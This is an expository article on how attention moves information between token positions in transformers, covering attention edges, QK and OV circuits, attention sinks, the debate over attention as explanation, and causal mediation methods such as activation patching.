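# How attention moves information between token positions to reach a transformer's prediction

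## How a transformer turns a sequence of tokens into a prediction

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence, usually text, computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each element, and revises those vectors in a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models still follow it. An operation called attention moves information from one element's vector to another's. To explain why a model gave a certain answer, researchers therefore have to find out which of these movements the answer depended on. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks.

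Most of this research concerns decoder-only language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "Beats Music is owned by", a model that learned the fact in training gives "Apple" a high probability.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. Common words usually form one token each, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) gives the example of "Pietro Mennea", which becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An embedding matrix then supplies one learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The same token always gets the same embedding, so the model needs a separate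 signal for word order. GPT-2 provides this by adding a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. A *position* is that place, together with all the vectors the model computes there.

Every layer has two parts: an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector already at the position:

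$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output at that position, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output. GPT-2 small, which researchers have used in many experiments, has 12 layers and vectors with 768 entries.

Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector after any layer equals the input embedding plus the outputs of all the attention layers and MLPs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel. The stream itself does no processing. Layers write to it and later layers read from it, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless another layer cancels it by adding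 the opposite.

The formula leaves out layer normalization, which centres and rescales the vector before each part of a layer uses it. For a fixed input, this amounts to a linear operation with a common scaling factor, so the normalized vector can still be written as a sum. But the factor depends on the whole vector, so removing one term slightly changes the scaling of all the others.

Models also differ in how they order attention and the MLP within a layer. In the standard layout, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has written to it, so it can process what attention added in the same layer. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Geva and colleagues study alongside GPT-2, runs the two in parallel, so its MLPs can't process that information until the next layer.

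### Why earlier tokens reach the prediction only through attention

An MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It uses the same weights at every position and takes no input from other positions. Layer normalization also works on each position separately. Attention's output at one position, by contrast, depends on the vectors at other positions. Geva and colleagues therefore describe MLP updates as local and attention updates as global, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for Anthropic's Claude models in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

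Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately scores candidates for the next one. It can't move information from other tokens, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Adding MLPs without attention would not let it use those other tokens. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a stack of MLPs could only guess what tends to follow "by" at the fifth or sixth position in a text, regardless of "Beats" and "Music".

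Information from an earlier token must cross at least one *attention edge* to affect the prediction. An attention edge is the connection by which one attention head (a unit within an attention layer) lets one position read from another. The position that reads is the *destination*, and the position it reads from is the *source*. Usage varies, and Geva and colleagues use "source" for the position that reads. Information can also cross several edges in stages, such as from "Beats" to "Music" in an early layer and from "Music" to "by" in a later one.

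The argument holds only where attention is the sole operation that moves information between positions, which is not the case in some recent models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that alternate full attention with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state forward from token to token. In these hybrids, information can reach the end of the prompt without crossing a full-attention edge. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers of hybrid models carry the target of a lookup in their state and build the vector at the final position that determines what full attention then retrieves. An experiment that blocks only the full-attention edges of such a model still lets information move through the recurrent layers.

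### Queries, keys, values and attention weights

An attention layer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors. The *query* sets what a destination looks for. The *key* sets what a source offers as a match, and the *value* is what the head copies from that source if it reads there. The *attention weight* is the share of the head's reading at destination $i$ that goes to source $j$:

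$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors, gives the score of the edge. The softmax function then turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Three sources with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score rises to 2, the weight on the first source drops to 0.47, although neither its key nor the query has changed. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce dot products so large that the softmax would hardly respond to small changes, which makes training difficult.

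Many newer models encode word order at this point instead of adding a position vector to the stream at the start. They use rotary position embeddings, which adjust each query and key according to its position in the sequence.

The head multiplies each source position's value vector by its attention weight and sums the results. An output matrix maps this sum back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at the destination position. The contribution from one source to the destination therefore depends on the value vector and the output matrix as well as the attention weight.

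A single head has only one set of weights per destination, and averaging over several sources blurs them together. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each layer eight heads, which can read from different positions at once. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. Among current models, Llama 3 shares keys and values within groups of heads, and DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values into a smaller vector. These changes save memory without changing the basic picture of edges and weights.

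### The causal mask and the prediction position

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $i$ because a position in a decoder-only model can read only from itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this with a *causal mask*, which sets the score of every edge from a later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those edges get a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once, and without it the model could copy the answer from the position to the right.

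Information therefore flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the vectors at the first "Mary" are the same in every layer whether the sentence continues with "John gave" or "Mary gave".

The transformer computes a final vector at every position, but to continue a prompt it uses only the vector at the last token, called the *prediction position*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the causal mask, under which no other position has access to the whole input. Whatever the last layer adds at an earlier position cannot affect the next token, because no attention layer remains to carry it to the prediction position.

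The causal mask is a feature of decoders. The original transformer also had an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, and encoder-only models such as BERT do the same. The last position has no special role in these models, so they commonly make their prediction at a marker token. A classifier may use a marker at the start of the input, and a model that fills in a missing word uses the marker that replaces the word.

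Even a short prompt has many edges. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, counting the comma, so each head has 105 permitted edges, including those from a position to itself. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 15,120 edges in total. Of these, 1,872 go directly from an earlier position to the prediction position.

### From the final vector to a prediction

An *unembedding* matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's *logit*, or raw score, is the dot product of its vector with the final, normalized residual stream at the prediction position. A softmax over all the logits gives each token's probability.

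Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Leaving layer normalization aside, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits each logit into one term for every head, one for every MLP and one for the embedding of the last token. Each term measures only a direct contribution. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing directly to the logit of "Apple" and still matter a great deal, because later heads and MLPs use its output.

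Researchers often track the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence about the book, that is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Exponentiating this difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has a logit of 12, the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. A head that promotes all names equally does not change the difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names.

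The difference compares only two names, so a positive value does not guarantee that the model predicts "Mary". A third token may score higher than either name, as *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) points out. The meaning of the sign also depends on the order of subtraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive value there means that the wrong name scores higher.

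### What has to travel in two example prompts

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" comes from Geva and colleagues' work on factual recall. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "by", which on its own gives little information about the answer. Information about both the subject, "Beats Music", and the relation, "is owned", has to reach that position, because the subject alone would allow any fact about the company and the relation alone would allow any owner. Since the mask prevents a position from attending to later ones, "Music" is the first position that can combine both halves of the name.

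The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so "Apple" has to come from the model's parameters, but the architecture doesn't determine where the lookup happens. MLPs at the position of "Music" might add information about Apple to the residual stream before any attention head reads it. Attention might instead move the company's identity to "by" first, with the lookup happening there. A head could also do the lookup while moving the information, if its value and output matrices turn a vector for Beats Music into one that favours "Apple". No single wrong answer competes with "Apple" as "John" does with "Mary", and Geva and colleagues measure the probability of the correct token instead of a logit difference.

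The second prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", is an example of indirect object identification, a task named by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their own example has "a drink" instead of "a book". Here the answer is in the prompt, and the difficulty is choosing the right name. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that would solve the task: find all the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

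To predict "Mary", the model needs two pieces of information at the final "to". One is the name "Mary", which a head can copy from where it occurs, and the other is a signal that "John" is the name to avoid. That signal can't come from "Mary" or the first "John", because the second "John" comes after both. A head at the second "John" can produce it by reading from the first, and another head can then copy it to the final "to". Alternatively, heads at "to" could read all three names directly, and later layers at that position could compare them.

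## What a single attention connection carries

The layer, head, destination position and source position together identify an attention edge. Each edge adds one vector to the residual stream at its destination, and we can derive that vector exactly with a little algebra.

Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the normalized residual-stream vector at source $j$, and let $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the head's value and output matrices. The head applies $W_O$ to the weighted sum of the values, but multiplying each term first and summing afterwards gives the same result. Leaving aside constant bias terms, the head's output at destination $i$ therefore splits into one term per source:

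$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V \tilde{x}_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j$$

The edge from $j$ to $i$ carries the term for source $j$. Elhage and colleagues show that the outputs of a layer's heads also add up. Software usually stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix, which equals running each head separately and summing the outputs. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the same decomposition and describe the terms as independent channels that meet at the destination. They call one head's term a "sub-edge" and use "edge" for the combined connection between two positions.

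The source vector already contains what earlier layers wrote there, so an edge from "Music" may carry information that came from "Beats". But each head copies only a small part of the source vector, because in GPT-2 small the value vector has 64 entries and the residual stream has 768.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

The formula's two factors come from different matrices. The query and key matrices set the weight $A_{ij}$, which determines where the head reads. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the *query-key circuit*, or QK circuit. The value and output matrices form the *output-value circuit*, or OV circuit, and determine the vector $W_O W_V \tilde{x}_j$, which is what the head copies from position $j$.

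The destination appears only in the first factor. If two positions read the same source through the same head with the same weight, they receive the same vector, even if their queries differ. Elhage and colleagues found a kind of error that follows from this in a small model with one attention layer and no MLPs. A head in that model can learn to attend to "keep" and raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But "keep" contributes the same content at "in" and at "at", so the head also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

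Heads can share one circuit and differ in the other. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes both circuits in terms of features, which are directions in the vector that stand for recognisable properties. The OV circuit of a simple copying head turns the feature "this token is X" into a feature that makes the model output X. An induction head, which continues a repeated sequence, has the same kind of OV circuit, but its QK circuit selects a source whose preceding token matches the current one. A previous-token head has a different OV circuit, which turns "this token is X" into "the previous token was X". These are informal research notes, and they describe idealised heads.

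To study copying on its own, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights fixed. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring layer normalization, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. In an ordinary run, however, a change to the source's residual stream can alter both the attention weight and the content copied, because the key and the value are both computed from that stream.

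### An example with three sources

Suppose a head at the prediction position reads from three sources, A, B and C. The OV circuit produces a vector for each source. With the final layer normalization held fixed, the dot product of that vector with the correct answer's unembedding vector is how much the source would raise the answer's logit if the head gave it a weight of 1.

| Source | Attention weight | Effect on the logit at full weight | Contribution |
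|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole head | 1.0 | | 1.3 |

The head adds 1.3 to the logit. B contributes nothing, even though it gets three times the weight of C, which contributes a little. If the content of A were −2 instead of 2, A would lower the logit by 1.2 despite having the largest weight.

B's contribution of zero measures only its direct effect on this logit, and a later layer may still use B's vector. The contributions are also calculated from the head's current attention weights. Blocking an edge changes the other weights too, because the softmax makes the remaining weights add up to 1.

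### Measuring the weight together with the content

An attention map, the usual picture of a head, plots only the second column of that table. How much the map misleads depends on how much the content varies from source to source. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this variation in BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran the model on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded, for every edge, the attention weight and the length of the source vector after the value and output matrices had transformed it. Multiplying the two gives the length of the vector that the edge adds.

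Within a head, the length of the transformed vector typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its average. For ordinary words, length had almost no relation to the attention weight (a rank correlation of −0.06). For the separator marker that follows each paragraph in BERT's input, the transformed vector tended to be shorter when the marker's weight was higher (−0.69). Earlier studies had reported that BERT attends heavily to this marker and to punctuation, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens generally contributed little once the vectors' lengths were included. Rarer words also tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank, while the weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06).

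The same team tested the measure in a German-to-English translation model by comparing the word pairs it recovered from attention with human judgements of which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8, while picking the one with the longest weighted vector lowered it to 25.0. Two dedicated alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0.

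A vector's length does not indicate its direction, so source B could add a very long vector perpendicular to the answer's unembedding vector and still contribute nothing to the logit. Ferrando and Voita account for direction by comparing each edge's vector with the total at the destination, so that a vector counts for more the closer it lies to that total. This measures how much an edge shapes the destination's whole vector. Measuring its effect on "Apple" in particular requires taking the dot product of the edge's vector with the unembedding vector of "Apple", as in the example.

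### Attention sinks

The separator marker in BERT is an example of an *attention sink*, a position that draws a large share of attention from many destinations. In GPT-2 the sink is the first position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that tokens in the second half of a text give it an average weight of about 0.56 across the heads of layers 4 to 11. The paper traces the sink mainly to position, since removing the position vectors greatly weakens it, and finds that the identity of the first token is not the cause. In "Beats Music is owned by", the first position holds "Beats" unless the researcher puts a start marker in front, so a head at "by" may attend strongly to "Beats" for reasons unrelated to the company.

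One reason for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no source has useful content. A source with almost no content can take that weight while adding almost nothing to the head's output. If we add a fourth source to the example above, with a content of 0 and a weight of 0.9, the weights on A, B and C shrink to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The sink's edge carries nothing, but its weight reduces what the other edges carry, so the head adds 0.13 to the logit instead of 1.3.

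Other sinks do carry something. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing, which they call "adaptive NOP" after the no-operation instruction in computing, from sinks that broadcast one shared vector to many positions. The two look the same on an attention map. They differ in the value vector, and a short bound shows why. If a head gives a sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

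$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector, measured in the same space as the output. A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink and outputs nothing must have a sink value no longer than a ninth of the longest value. A broadcasting sink has a value of ordinary length, and the updates it produces at different destinations are all roughly multiples of one vector.

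Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2-G, a transformer that processes patches of an image as its tokens. One group of sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth of the usual length. The other, in deeper layers, had values of normal length and nearly identical updates. When the researchers set the value of a do-nothing sink to zero in pretrained vision transformers, the final vectors barely changed. Removing the attention to it was much more disruptive, as the arithmetic above would suggest. For broadcasting sinks, both changes had substantial effects. Replacing the sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect, so most of what these sinks broadcast does not depend on the image.

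These experiments used vision models, in which every position can read from every other, so they don't establish how sinks in a decoder-only language model divide between the two kinds. But they show that an edge isn't necessarily empty just because its source is a sink.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before most of this work, researchers were explaining a model's output by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that practice, mainly on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, rather than transformers. The LSTM read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention step then averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

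Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure was the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to small changes in a word, and the other was the change in output after deleting the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to at least 0.65 on every classification dataset. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low correlations because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

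"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights would have changed a model's prediction. It shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The search often found such weights. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but weights that favoured "was" gave the same output. However, when a model detected diabetes in a patient's hospital notes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words carried most of the evidence.

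In the three-source example, if A, B and C each had a content of 1.3, the head would add 1.3 whatever its attention weights were. An LSTM comes close to this when it spreads the same information over many word vectors.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the rest. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights for each text separately, instead of computing them with the model's trained parameters, so no single model had produced all the alternative weights. Many weightings could be expected to give the same result, because film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the model output only one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

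Their own tests used the same kind of LSTM classifier:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task hardly needs attention and can't settle the question. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For one class of the diabetes data it varied widely, which makes the alternative weights found there less remarkable.
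- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's outputs while attending differently. It succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though its weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. When the simpler network used the second model's weights, its diabetes score dropped to 0.503. It also did worse on both sentiment datasets, but not on a task about types of anaemia.

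Jain and Wallace's narrower claim still holds after these tests. A model can reach nearly the same output with quite different attention weights, so a map of the weights does not identify the words responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with models trained to produce such weights, but they also showed that learned weights are far from arbitrary, since a different network could benefit from them. They conclude that whether the weights explain an output depends on whether one wants a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

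Newer evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Averaging over heads could hide a difference in a single head, but the overall pattern of attention clearly did not distinguish failure from success. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) notes that attention maps remain a common debugging tool. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using them to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the model.

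### Following weights through several layers

An attention weight in layer 10 of a transformer is harder to trace to an input token than a weight in a single attention step, because it refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace such weights back to the input tokens.

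Both start by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$. To represent the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward, they mix in the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

*Attention rollout* treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the entries along each path and sums over all paths between an input token and a later position, which is equivalent to multiplying the layers' matrices together. *Attention flow* treats the entries as capacities and computes the largest flow the connections could carry between the two. Suppose "Music" attends to "Beats" with a weight of 0.8 in one layer, and "by" attends to "Music" with a weight of 0.6 in the next. Halving these weights gives entries of 0.4 and 0.3. Rollout assigns this path 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, while flow allows 0.3, the smaller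 of the two capacities. Flow is much slower to compute because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To estimate each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The final layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage of rollout and flow nearly disappeared in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. In that model, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

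*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes the original evaluation of rollout and flow for comparing them only with raw attention. It proposes an alternative that uses gradients to produce a separate map for each possible answer. Rollout and flow can't do this because their calculations don't depend on the answer, so the same weights give the same map for "Mary" and "John".

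Rollout uses an identity matrix to represent the residual connections, although Mondal and Jagtap criticise it for ignoring them. Its weakness is that it gives attention and the residual stream equal weight, however long their actual vectors are. Both methods also leave out the value and output matrices and the MLPs, and averaging the heads gives a head that copies the answer the same weight as one that does nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the causal mask in decoder-only models biases both methods towards early tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can read. That correction would not remove a sink. More than half of GPT-2's attention in layers 4 to 11 goes to the first position, so rollout would trace much of the prediction back to the first token ("Beats" or "When"), even through edges that copy almost nothing.

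## What it means for a connection to cause a prediction

Suppose an attention head at the final "to" reads from "Mary", and the model predicts "Mary". Saying that this connection caused the prediction means that the output would have been different if the connection had carried something else. The claim is precise only once the researcher specifies what the connection carries instead, which number measures the output, and what the rest of the model does when the connection is changed.

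The alternative usually comes from a second prompt, whose wording limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", as an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Replacing an internal vector with its counterpart from "The Louvre is in" tests whether the vector carries information about the landmark. Using the counterpart from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead tests whether it carries information about the prompt's language. A vector can matter in one test and not in the other. The result also depends on how the output is measured, because an edge that raises the logits of both names equally can change the probability of "Mary" but not the logit difference.

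After changing one edge, a researcher can either let the later layers respond to the change or hold their outputs at the original values.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for this choice comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect compares patients with and without the drug. For the direct effect, each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

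In a transformer, the prompt corresponds to the drug and the edge to the aspirin. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the output, for instance the logit difference, when the model runs on prompt $p$ while the edge carries the vector it would carry on prompt $q$. With a clean prompt $c$ and a corrupted prompt $r$, the effects of changing the prompt from $r$ to $c$ are:

$$\text{total} = Y(c,c) - Y(r,r)$$
$$\text{direct, bypassing the edge} = Y(c,r) - Y(r,r)$$
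$$\text{indirect, through the edge} = Y(r,c) - Y(r,r)$$

Pearl's direct and indirect effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can both take a drug and not take it, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like.

The *total effect* of the edge itself is the change in output when its vector changes and everything later responds. This equals the prompt's indirect effect through the edge. The edge's *direct effect* is the part that travels along the residual stream straight to the unembedding, while all later heads and MLPs keep their original outputs. The rest is the edge's *indirect effect*, which passes through later components. Wang and colleagues use "direct" slightly more broadly, also counting routes through MLPs that avoid other heads.

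Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend these definitions to any route through a network. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, its output contains the input four times, once for each route:

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

In an ordinary run, all four copies are equal. Changing only $x_3$ measures the effect of the route through both layers, while the other three routes still start from the original input.

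An edge can have a large total effect and no direct effect. The edge from the first "John" to the second is an example, because what it writes can affect the answer only if a later head reads it. The same is true of every edge that ends before the prediction position, or 13,104 of this prompt's 15,120 edges in GPT-2 small.

Even an edge that ends at "to" may affect the prediction only indirectly. Suppose an early head writes a vector at "to" that is perpendicular to the unembedding vectors of both names. Suppose also that a later head copies names, and that attending to "Mary" with a weight of 1 would raise the logit difference by 4, while attending to "John" with a weight of 1 would lower it by 4. With the early head's vector in place, the later head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.8 and "John" 0.1, which adds 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8 to the logit difference. Without that vector, both names get 0.45 and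 the later head adds nothing. The early edge therefore has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 2.8.

The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. If an edge directly adds 3 to the logit difference and a later head subtracts 1 in response, the total effect is 2. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that you can't use ordinary patching to distinguish this case from one in which the whole effect runs through the later head. To separate them, you have to patch individual routes.

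### Necessity and sufficiency

Two experiments are possible with the same pair of prompts. In *noising*, the model runs on the clean prompt while the edge carries its corrupted vector. If the output suffers, the edge was necessary for it. In *denoising*, the model runs on the corrupted prompt while the edge carries its clean vector. If the right answer comes back, the edge was sufficient to restore it. In the notation above:

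$$\text{noising effect} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,r)$$
$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(r,c) - Y(r,r)$$

The two would be equal if the effects of the edge and of the rest of the model were additive. Otherwise they differ by an interaction term, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose the answer depends on two edges, A and B, and the output is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. In an AND gate, the correct answer requires both edges, while in an OR gate either edge is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third case, the ADDER gate, where each edge contributes half of the output in this example.

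| Gate | Clean run | Noise A only | Noise B only | Corrupted run | Denoise A only | Denoise B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a prediction needs both of two edges (an AND gate), noising either edge destroys the answer, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either edge is sufficient (an OR gate), noising one does no harm, and denoising one restores the answer. A researcher who only denoised single edges in an AND gate, or only noised single edges in an OR gate, would wrongly conclude that neither edge matters. Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where a model has redundant heads.

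Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he is treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect of the treatment is zero, because it is measured with the patient not taking aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero. The treatment still cures him, because when treated he takes both the drug and the aspirin, and the cure, like an AND gate, needs both.

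Automated searches that test edges one at a time have the same problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes a denoising search on an AND gate. The search restores A, finds no change, and discards A as irrelevant but leaves its clean vector in place. Restoring B then brings back the answer, so the search keeps only B. If it had started with B, it would have kept only A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining noising with denoising to recover complete gates.

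"Sufficient" also means less here than in ordinary speech. Another toy model from Heimersheim and Nanda completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, denoising the head's output doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron does, because its clean value already reflects both words. A late component can therefore be sufficient even though earlier ones did most of the computation. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", the edge from "Nobel" becomes sufficient too, although the model hasn't changed.

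### Mediation analysis of gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studying how GPT-2 associates occupations with gender. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

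For attention, Vig and colleagues used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. To find the indirect effect through a head, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it has when the prompt contains "he".

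This intervention changes where a head reads and leaves the value vectors alone. That loses little in this design because the two prompts differ only in the last word. The causal mask therefore makes the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" identical in both prompts, so an edge from either word to the pronoun can differ only in its weight. If the prompts differed in an earlier word, patching the weights alone would miss any change in what the head copies.

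On one set of these prompts, Winobias, the total effect was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. With random weights, GPT-2 small scored 0.07. These figures come from a filtered set, which left out prompts with a negative total effect and then the quarter of the remaining prompts with the smallest effects. Without the filter, the total effect falls to 0.115 in GPT-2 small and 0.660 in GPT-2 XL.

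A few heads accounted for the indirect effect, the part that ran through attention. In GPT-2 small, changing the weights of 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. In every version except a small distilled one, the indirect effect through all heads together was larger than the direct effect. The direct effect may include the pronoun's own associations, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely no matter whom the sentence mentions.

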